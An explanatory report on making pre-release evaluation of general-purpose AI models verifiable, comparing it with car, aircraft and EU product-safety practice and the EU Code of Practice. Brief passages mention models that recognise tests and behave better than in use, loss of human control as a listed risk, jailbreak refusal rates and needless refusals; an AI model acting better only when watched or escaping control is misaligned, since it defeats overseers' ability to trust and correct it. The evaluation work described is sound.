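# Structuring pre-deployment evaluation of general-purpose AI models into verifiable requirements

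## What is a verifiable requirement for an AI model?

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's practices before the model is released. The developer does this testing, sometimes with outside evaluators, and usually publishes scores and descriptions of behaviour. A verifiable requirement goes further by stating what must be true, precisely enough that two competent checkers with the same evidence would agree on whether the model meets it. Car and aircraft makers have long worked from such requirements.

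AI developers have less established guidance to draw on. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST held open for comment until March 2026. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" but gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

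### The model and its tests

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models.

The model is only one part of the system people use. The system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters, and often scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) illustrates the difference between a model and a system with a self-parking car. Good results for the object-recognition model do not make the car safe, because the car must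 also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

Before a model is released, evaluators test what it can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) and how well its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get round them. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models classifies offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias as propensities.

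Evaluators can easily measure one of these while meaning to measure another. If the safeguards are on during a capability test, a low score may mean only that the model declined to answer. A badly chosen prompt can also hide an ability, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends recording whether safeguards were on or off and justifying the choice.

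### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people face the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

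A model's ability to write working attack code is a hazard. The harm might be a hospital losing its patient records. The risk depends on who has access to the model, whether they get past its safeguards and whether the hospital has already fixed the flaw that the code exploits. A capability score therefore measures the hazard but leaves most of the risk unmeasured. Even so, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the leading companies currently rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

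ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends partly on "the current values of society". Some risk always remains. The guide advises replacing the word "safe" where possible with the objective, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". The term "safe model" also fails to name an objective, and it is harder to interpret than "safety helmet" because buyers already know what a helmet is for.

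Verification checks that a product meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those were the right requirements. The International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (INCOSE, 2023) phrases these as "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" A model can pass every test of its refusals and still fail validation because the test requests look nothing like what attackers send. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" to mean checking a newly trained model on a separate dataset, and the AI Act's term "validation data" follows that usage. A developer who reports that a model "passed validation" may mean either sense.

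### The parts of a requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018) defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. INCOSE treats a requirement as an agreed obligation, and considers it verifiable if its wording allows verification "to the approving authority's satisfaction". Because that definition leaves much to the authority's judgment, a stricter test is whether two independent checkers would agree that a model meets the requirement. This test is more useful when the developer and an outside evaluator may want different answers.

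For an AI model, a requirement that could pass this test has seven parts.

A verifiable requirement starts with the model's exact version and configuration, because one name can cover several of them. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but lifted Fable's safeguards in some areas for Mythos. Smaller differences, such as the system prompt, also matter. In tests, both gave worse responses than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of its own chat application. A business that uses the model without that prompt can't be sure of the same improvement.

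A verifiable requirement specifies the conditions of use, which cover who is asking, in what languages, with which tools and over how many attempts. It also specifies the quantity measured, the threshold it must reach, and how sure the checker must be that the true value, not just the value in one test, lies on the right side of that threshold. Finally, it specifies whether the claim covers only the test questions or all questions like them. NIST has tested a statistical method for estimating performance on the wider set of questions, using 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks.

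The evidence to keep includes more than a summary score. The Network's list includes the full inputs and outputs, the automated grader's logs, the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test code, all settings, and the assumptions on which the result depends. The assumptions are the easiest part to leave out, because the result can be calculated without stating them.

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stores each requirement with its rationale, verification method and acceptance criteria, and links it to dated evidence. In the paper's example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis from a poor image. This need is turned into a measurable rule that the service must abstain when a blur score exceeds 0.35, and the rule is turned into a test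 on blurred images. Verdicts are pass, fail or inconclusive, and under the default policy a missing test makes the verdict inconclusive. The tool also flags vague wording, but it doesn't check meaning, so it doesn't catch a clearly worded requirement about the wrong thing.

### Rewriting "the model refuses dangerous requests"

This sentence is a poor requirement by INCOSE's rules because it does not define "dangerous" and gives no number or conditions. Read literally, it also requires a refusal every time, and INCOSE warns against unachievable absolutes.

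Published results usually fall short of being requirements. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.) This is a clear improvement, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether 91.5% is enough, because it comes with no threshold.

A full version might run as follows. The model is imaginary and every number is illustrative.

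| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Model M, version 4.1, in the public chat application, with system prompt 12 and the safeguards set as for release |
| Conditions of use | A user with an ordinary account asks in English for help breaking into a computer system, using a jailbreak from a fixed list of 20, and makes ten attempts |
| Quantity measured | The share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers contains help that a written grading guide classes as usable |
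| Threshold | At most 2% |
| Confidence | The upper 95% confidence limit (one-sided) is at most 2%, on 1,000 requests drawn at random from a pool kept out of training |
| Evidence | All prompts, answers and grades, with version numbers and settings, for five years |
| Assumptions | The pool resembles real misuse; the model behaves in the test as it does in use; the configuration stays the same after the test |

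The confidence line makes the requirement stricter than a 2% cap on the observed failure rate. With 1,000 requests, a model passes with 12 failures, because the upper limit is about 1.9%, but not with 13, although 1.3% is well under the threshold. Fifteen failures are compatible with a true rate above or below 2%, so the parties should agree beforehand whether that result counts as a fail or calls for a larger test.

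The number of attempts also matters. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of giving usable help, a user with ten tries would succeed about 18% of the time. Two evaluators could both report "2%" for very different models if one measured success per answer and the other measured success over ten tries.

This requirement needs a second one alongside it, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first. The second might be that the same configuration declines at most 3% of 1,000 harmless security questions (again an illustrative figure). Developers already track both kinds of failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and makes fewer needless refusals. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against hacking and accepted that its filters would still block some harmless uses.

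### What the rewriting settles

The table's wording avoids some disputes, such as what counts as a refusal. Claude Fable 5 passes queries on certain topics to a weaker model, which then answers. People could disagree about whether that is a refusal, but under this wording what matters is whether the user got usable help. The wording also removes an ambiguity between developers' figures. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high "harmless response rates", which are not refusal rates, since a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly without refusing it. A developer also can't answer a bad result by pointing to a different configuration.

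Larger disagreements remain. The table does not show that 2% is the right threshold. That is a matter for risk assessment, because it depends on how much harm one successful request could do and how much harm people will tolerate. The pool of requests may also miss the approach a real attacker would take, and a refusal does not show that the person gave up rather than finding help elsewhere.

The model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would in use. Evaluators can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a lack of such remarks does not rule the problem out. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests in a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". All of these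 doubts belong in the assumptions row, where a checker can at least see them and ask for evidence.

### Requirements on the model, the testing and the organisation

The requirement in the table applies to the model in a given configuration. Requirements can also apply to the testing process, such as a rule that no question used to tune prompts or settings may appear in the set that produces the reported result. A checker can verify this by comparing the two lists of questions. The Network ranks breaches of this rule among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests as a rule of thumb that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the questions and keep the rest for the final score.

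A requirement on the organisation concerns what the company does. For example, BCLP reports that under the AI Act's timelines, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Dated records are enough to check whether it did so. "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", which METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists alongside record keeping in an outline of a developer's safety framework, is harder to check. Two checkers could read the same files and disagree about whether a company has a healthy risk culture, even though it may matter more than any deadline.

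Keeping the levels separate prevents a failure at one level from being mistaken for a failure at another. If tuning questions leaked into the final set, the test has failed, not the model, and the verdict on the model goes back to inconclusive. Similarly, a late incident report is not evidence about the model's refusal rate.

### How often do safety tests state their requirements?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of AI agents, which are models that use tools to act over several steps. They took search terms from 15 papers they already knew and searched a preprint archive for papers from January 2022 to March 2026. The search returned 553 papers, of which 413 remained after they excluded work on robotics and reinforcement learning. A language model then screened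 titles and abstracts and removed 112 papers that proposed no benchmark. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed closely with a human author's. The team inspected the other 301 papers by hand and kept 80.

They sorted these by what each benchmark lays down about the agent's behaviour:

| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 38 | 11 | 49 |
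| Goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for one task only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) state no verifiable requirement, because they have either no policy or only goals. In a typical benchmark with no policy, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but has no instruction that safety outranks obedience. A goals-only benchmark might include the line "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without defining "unsafe". A verifiable rule, from a test of an airline's booking agent, is that the agent cannot help if the customer has already flown any part of the trip.

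None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has verifiable rules that apply across tasks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to scope. An airline agent has a few tools and a bounded job, so its rules can be listed in advance. Scope cannot fully explain the absence, though, because 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks also lack such rules.

The count covers only agent benchmarks, not all pre-release tests, and benchmarks reflect researchers' interests more than what companies demand of a product. A benchmark with no stated policy still has a scoring method, so the expected behaviour exists somewhere, if only in the answer key. But answer keys can be inconsistent. When the team tried to infer one benchmark's rules from its labels, they found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was "qualified". The correct response was to refuse on privacy grounds for one and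 to answer for the other.

Even a stated rule can leave room for judgement. One benchmark forbids its agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but people can disagree about what counts as explicitly asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that a computer could enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Any two checkers would agree on whether an agent had followed that rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back".

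## How do other industries turn safety into testable requirements?

Safety engineers in other industries also start with goals that are too vague to test, such as "the steering must be safe". Over several decades, they have developed ways to turn these goals into measurable requirements. Car makers rate each hazard and set stricter requirements for those with higher ratings. Aircraft makers agree with a regulator on which rules they must meet and how they will prove that they meet them. For many other products sold in the EU, the law sets broad requirements and technical standards supply the details.

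### Faults in cars

ISO 26262 is the basic safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. It covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software error.

Engineers start by describing a function of the car and listing how it could fail in different driving situations. They then rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, as Salako and Muhammad explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Severity is how serious the injuries could be, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and controllability is how easily the driver or people nearby could still avoid harm.

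Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D (the strictest). Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. A hazard is level D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales, and a one-class improvement on any scale lowers the level by one step. For example, an electric steering lock engaging on the motorway is level D because the crash could be fatal, cars are moving for most of the time they are in use, and a driver who can't steer can do almost nothing. If most drivers could still avoid a crash, the hazard would be level C.

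From the hazardous event, engineers derive a safety goal for the whole car, and from the goal they derive requirements on individual parts. For the steering lock the chain might look like this (the wording and numbers are illustrative):

| Step | Steering lock |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The lock engages at motorway speed |
| Integrity level | D |
| Safety goal | The steering must not lock while the car is moving |
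| Requirement on the software | Send the lock command only after the measured speed has stayed at zero for two seconds |
| Requirement on the hardware | A separate switch cuts power to the lock's motor whenever the wheels turn |
| Test | Feed in false speed readings and confirm that the lock never engages |

The level sets how rigorous the work on these parts must be and how independent the checkers must be from the developers. Salako and Muhammad point out that, besides evidence about the finished car, ISO 26262 requires written safety requirements for the software, tests of each software unit, and tests of the units working together. For software, though, level D means that the developers used the strictest methods, in the expectation that these leave fewer errors. It does not represent a measured failure rate.

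IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels, with a table of measures for each. According to *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), the integrity levels for cars adapt that principle, as does a similar classification for medical software.

### When two parts share a requirement

Level D work is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts if each part could prevent the hazard alone. For example, one level D requirement can become two level B requirements. In the steering lock, the software and the power switch could each have to meet one of these, because the lock can't engage unless both fail.

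The split is justified only if the two parts fail independently. Suppose each part fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both parts fail together on one occasion in a million. But if both rely on the same speed sensor, and that sensor causes a tenth of each part's failures, they fail together on about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and have to rule it out before they can count the two parts as redundant. Two copies of the same program aren't independent, since any error in one is also in the other.

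Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building this kind of redundancy into a single neural network. Separate branches would process data from the camera and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and then merge them into one internal representation. If the camera failed, the lidar branch would still supply a picture of the road. The researchers compare the branches to the independent subsystems of ISO 26262, but the comparison is loose because, in the implementation they outline, software converts the lidar readings into the camera's image format and one network then processes the combined picture. An error in that network, or in anything after the merge, could corrupt the results from both sensors at once. The proposal is a concept without test results, and the researchers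 leave verifying independence to future work.

### Harm with nothing broken

A car's automatic emergency braking can mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake hard on an empty road, even when every sensor works and the software meets its specification. ISO 26262 doesn't address this kind of hazard, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, does. It covers harm caused by the limits of the design itself, especially in functions that rely on complex sensors to interpret the surroundings.

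*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for assessing a car's safety. Engineers specify the system, identify hazardous behaviour and decide how much remaining risk would be acceptable. They then search for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or an unusual road layout. If a weakness is too serious, they change the design and repeat the process. Otherwise they test known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for instance by driving a test fleet for a long time. Before release they write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and after release they monitor the cars on the road to check their estimate of that risk.

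To decide what is acceptable, engineers compare the system with a benchmark. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The human rate comes from traffic statistics. If a country's drivers covered 600 billion kilometres in a year and had 300,000 rear-end collisions (again, invented figures), the benchmark would be one per 2 million kilometres. Engineers can then add a safety factor.

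Betschinske and colleagues note that this benchmark is too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. Most unintended braking does no harm, because there may be nobody close behind. But the comparison also credits the system with preventing every rear-end collision, which no real system does.

ISO 21448 deals with the excess strictness by breaking the accepted rate of harm into factors:

accepted harm rate = rate of hazardous behaviour × probability of exposure × probability that the situation is uncontrollable × probability of severe harm

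Each probability is conditional on the one before. For unintended braking, exposure is the chance that another vehicle is following closely, uncontrollability is the chance that its driver can't stop in time, and the last factor is the chance that the resulting collision seriously injures someone.

Suppose society accepts one serious injury per 100 million hours of driving, and each of the three probabilities is 0.1. Then one in 1,000 cases of unintended braking ends in serious injury, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Dividing the accepted injury rate by 0.001 gives the highest acceptable rate of unintended braking, once per 100,000 hours. Engineers can test whether a car meets this limit without waiting for injuries.

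Under the standard's usual statistical assumptions, a car passes if it shows no hazardous behaviour over a distance or time equal to −ln(α) divided by the permitted rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is worse than permitted. With α at 5%, the numerator is about 3. If the engineers compared unintended braking directly with the accepted harm rate, they would have to drive about 300 million hours. The factors reduce this to about 300,000 hours, which a hundred test cars driving ten hours a day could finish in 300 days instead of some 820 years. A single case of unintended braking during the test means failure, and the engineers can't simply extend the test to make up for it, because repeated extensions would raise the chance of passing a bad car.

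That thousandfold difference depends entirely on the three probabilities. If each were really 0.2 instead of 0.1, a car that braked for no reason once in 100,000 hours would cause eight times the accepted harm. Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if an engineer measures controllability across all driving instead of only when another vehicle is close behind. Betschinske and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Putze and colleagues, add that several kinds of hazardous behaviour may lead to the same harm, so their combined contributions must stay within a single limit. A system that drives continuously also influences the situations it gets into. For example, a car that keeps a longer distance from the vehicle in front changes its own exposure, so figures from other cars may not apply to it.

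Engineers can also divide the hazardous behaviour itself into parts and estimate the rate of each. For example, a car can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, so engineers can estimate how often pedestrians appear and how often the system misses one that is present, then multiply the results. Each estimate can use different data, and estimating how often pedestrians appear takes much less driving than estimating how often the system misses them. However, the chances of error add up, so if each estimate holds with 97.5% confidence, the combined figure holds with at least 95%.

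Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing the amount of test driving, including these two. They found that each had some shortcoming and that none could fully replace driving on real roads, though they describe their ratings as subjective.

### Aircraft and the agreed plan

A new type of airliner can't enter service until a regulator has certified its design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer first settle the certification basis, the list of rules that apply to that design. If the existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

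The manufacturer then draws up a certification plan that pairs each rule with a means of showing compliance, such as a calculation, a laboratory test, an inspection or a test flight. One US rule for large airliners requires that everyone on board be able to reach the ground within 90 seconds, using no more than half of the exits. The manufacturer can show this with a full rehearsal in a darkened cabin or, if the FAA agrees, with a mix of smaller tests and analysis. Once the manufacturer and the FAA have agreed on the plan, the manufacturer carries it out, and the FAA decides whether the results show compliance.

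Because the plan is written before testing, a manufacturer can't switch to an easier test after a bad result. It also keeps the regulator from quietly raising the standard once the aircraft has passed. Anyone reading the plan can see which rules have no test, long before the aircraft flies.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI models on the FAA's pattern, cites US commercial aviation's record of two deaths since 2010, across more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. It also excludes two crashes abroad of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment had relied on pilots to recognise and correct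 the problem, but US accident investigators later found that its simulator tests had not reproduced all the cockpit alarms that the fault would set off. In car-safety terms, Boeing had overestimated controllability, and following the agreed certification plan did not reveal the error. Certification is also not the only reason for the good years, since pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers prevent accidents too.

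*Certified Safe* applies the aircraft scheme's pairing of rules and proofs to AI. While a developer trains a large model, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. The main obstacles the proposal identifies include the lack of a specific and complete set of requirements and of reliable experiments to demonstrate them, both of which the aircraft scheme already has.

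### Broad laws and precise standards

EU product law divides the work of setting requirements between lawmakers and engineers. The law sets essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve but not how. For example, the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" and that its data have "appropriate statistical properties". Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a system meets either requirement.

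Harmonised standards supply the missing detail. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how they are written. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, naming the legal provisions that need support. A technical committee drafts the text in a controlled vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex links the clauses to the provisions they support, and independent consultants check the links. National standards bodies then comment and vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished standard and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

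That publication creates a presumption of conformity. If a company follows the standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. In its request for high-risk AI standards, the European Commission ties the presumption to the Act's Articles 9 to 15, which range from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity. The presumption is limited to what each standard covers, so following a standard on logging would not show that a system is accurate.

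Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this itself or brings in an outside body. In either case, a good standard reduces disputes over compliance because everyone involved knows what counts as proof.

The EU's rules for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19 are precise enough to leave laboratories little to interpret. As Pouget and Zuhdi describe, the rules specify the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople carry out the test, the measurements to record and the thresholds for acceptance. The Commission wrote these rules itself as "common specifications", which it can do instead of relying on the standards bodies.

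AI standards are unlikely to be that precise in every case. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can define test methods but can't set one threshold for every use, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the thresholds to separate standards for each sector. Some thresholds are also political. The AI Act covers fundamental rights such as non-discrimination as well as physical safety, and Pouget and Zuhdi report that standards writers at CEN and CENELEC doubt they have the expertise or authority to decide how much risk to a right is acceptable.

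### Where the AI Act's standards stand

The standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, are far behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. At the time of the October 2026 update, one harmonised standard existed and the others were still in development.

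The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained harmonised status on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The standard places requirements on the organisation, covering how it governs, documents and controls its development work. A company can now use it to show that it has the management system the Act demands. There is still no harmonised standard for how accurate the company's hiring software must be or how well that software must resist attack, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything" is an overstatement.

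The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery apply from August 2028. The process for developing the standards is also in dispute. On 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

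Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested what a developer can do in the meantime. They assessed software that reads emotions from faces, originally part of an art installation, against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version failed, in part because its data included too little information on race and age to check whether it worked equally well for everyone. After the team rebuilt the model and added the missing data, the system met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of the catalogue's six dimensions that the team examined. The exercise produced a better system and a full set of documents, but it could not establish compliance with the AI Act because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and carries no presumption of conformity.

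Standards for general-purpose models are even further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What the methods presuppose

Different as they are, these methods all depend on a described use, known failure mechanisms, past failure data and a stable design.

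Engineers can't set testable safety requirements without a description of how the product will be used. A car maker can't rate exposure without knowing where and how people will drive, and a test fleet's record means little unless its routes resemble those customers will drive. These descriptions can be narrow. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the claim about a car's safety monitor applies to city driving by day on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The same car in a slightly faster speed band counts as a separate case.

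Engineers also need to know how the product can fail. They can break conventional software into small components, check each one alone and then check the combination. Pouget and Zuhdi compare such software to an engine and most machine-learning systems to the human body, which nobody designed part by part. IEC 61508 advises against using AI in safety-critical systems for this reason. ISO 21448 is somewhat less strict. It requires a search for unknown dangerous scenarios, but engineers must still be able to name the hazardous behaviour they are looking for, such as a car braking for no reason, even if they don't know all its causes.

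The numbers usually come from records of earlier failures. Traffic statistics supply the benchmark for emergency braking, and data from decades of collisions help engineers estimate how often a crash at a given speed causes serious injury. The quality of these records matters as much as their quantity. Salako and Muhammad imagine a log of 50,000 decisions by the safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many were missed dangers. They show mathematically that even a cautious reading of such coarse data can make a system look safer than it is. Better records still leave some doubt, because when the monitor brakes and no crash follows, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it had not braked.

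Finally, the design must stay the same long enough for old evidence to still apply. If a car brakes for no reason during its qualifying drive, the engineers may have to modify it and restart the count. They can sometimes save time by reusing recordings from an older model, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that this could bias the result unless the engineers show that the old and new data are equivalent. Salako and Muhammad's example specifies software version 5.2, so the evidence would not automatically carry over to version 5.3.

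## What must developers already show before release?

In the EU, a company that wants to release one of the most advanced AI models must assess and reduce the risks that model poses to society. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers start by listing risks and end by justifying the release in writing, but they choose most of the thresholds used in the process. California also relies on rules that companies write for themselves, while the US federal government uses a threshold that it keeps secret.

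The chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that developers can show they comply with the Act in other ways.

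### From a list of risks to a decision

Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to consider four risks. The model might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it might make large cyberattacks easier, it might manipulate whole populations or powerful decision-makers, or it might escape human control. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2).

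The developer then gathers background information, such as incident records and experts' views, tests the model, and works out step by step how each scenario could unfold. It uses all of this to estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measures 3.1 to 3.4). The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, which leaves far more room for argument than the failure rates that car makers work with.

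Appendix 3 sets conditions for the tests in this full assessment, but not for quicker checks during development. The results must be accurate, reproducible and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must be at least as good as potential misusers at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, and they must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. If the case for release depends on safeguards, testers must also attack those, for example with jailbreaks. Outside evaluators normally run tests as well.

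Measure 4.2 allows the developer to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, strengthen its safeguards and assess it again. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it reached its decision (Measure 7.2).

The AI Office doesn't approve the model before release. It receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but if it considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the justification but can leave out the detailed test results, so people could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees those results. The FAA, by contrast, agrees on the tests with an aircraft maker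 before anyone runs them.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The Code's closest equivalent to an acceptance criterion is the risk tier. For each of the four listed risks, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also explain which safeguards each tier requires and why this keeps the risk acceptable.

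Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 simulated company networks and counts how many it can break into without help. Fewer than 30 puts it in tier 1, 30 to 59 in tier 2, and 60 or more in tier 3 (all numbers here are invented). In tier 2, the developer must vet anyone who wants to use the model for security work. The model breaks into 24, so its raw score puts it in tier 1, where no vetting is required.

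The developer must then add a safety margin. Measure 4.1 names three uncertainties the margin must account for: the model's abilities may grow after the test, the test may have understated them, and people may bypass the safeguards. One of the Code's examples is the accuracy of similar past assessments. If outside researchers later got the developer's last two models to break into 8 and 11 more networks than its own testers had, a margin of 11 would be easy to defend. That would raise the new model's result from 24 to 35 and put it in tier 2, while a margin of 5 would raise it to 29 and leave the model in tier 1.

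Whether users need vetting therefore depends on the margin the developer chooses. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not say how to calculate it. The report must include details of the margin, so the AI Office could see that the developer chose 5. It could object, but it could not cite a numerical limit that the developer had breached.

The rule about an unreached tier is much easier to check, but also easy to satisfy without making anyone safer. The developer could set its top tier at all 100 networks and still comply if its model broke into 99. Only the duty to justify the tiers guards against this. The tiers below an unreached one may also be unsafe, and the developer may sell a model in tier 2 as long as it determines that the risk is acceptable.

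### Which clauses could two checkers agree on?

Almost every step in the Code combines something a checker could look up with something that needs judgement:

| Step | Checkable as written | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | The four listed risks are included | Whether the developer missed any others |
| Write scenarios | Every risk has scenarios | Whether their number and detail are "appropriate" |
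| Test the model | The tests include open-ended exploration | Whether the methods are "at least state-of-the-art" |
| Estimate the risk | The estimate covers probability and severity | Whether the estimate is any good |
| Set tiers | At least one tier is above the model's level | Whether the tiers are in the right places |
| Add a safety margin | The report gives details of the margin | Whether the margin is large enough |
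| Decide | The developer recorded a decision and its reasons | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Report | The report arrived on time, with at least five random samples from each relevant test | Whether the justification holds up |

A checker could use the developer's files to confirm everything in the middle column and still not know whether the model was safe enough to release.

Some of the Code's numbers are also less binding than they appear. Appendix 3 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. The number of days is easy to verify, but the figure is an example, not a minimum, so a developer that allowed ten days could argue that its test was one of the exceptions.

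The five random samples are a firm but low minimum. Suppose a software fault spoils 5% of the runs in a test, making the model look weaker than it is. Five samples would include a spoiled run only about 23% of the time. The AI Office would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples only if it has a reason to be suspicious.

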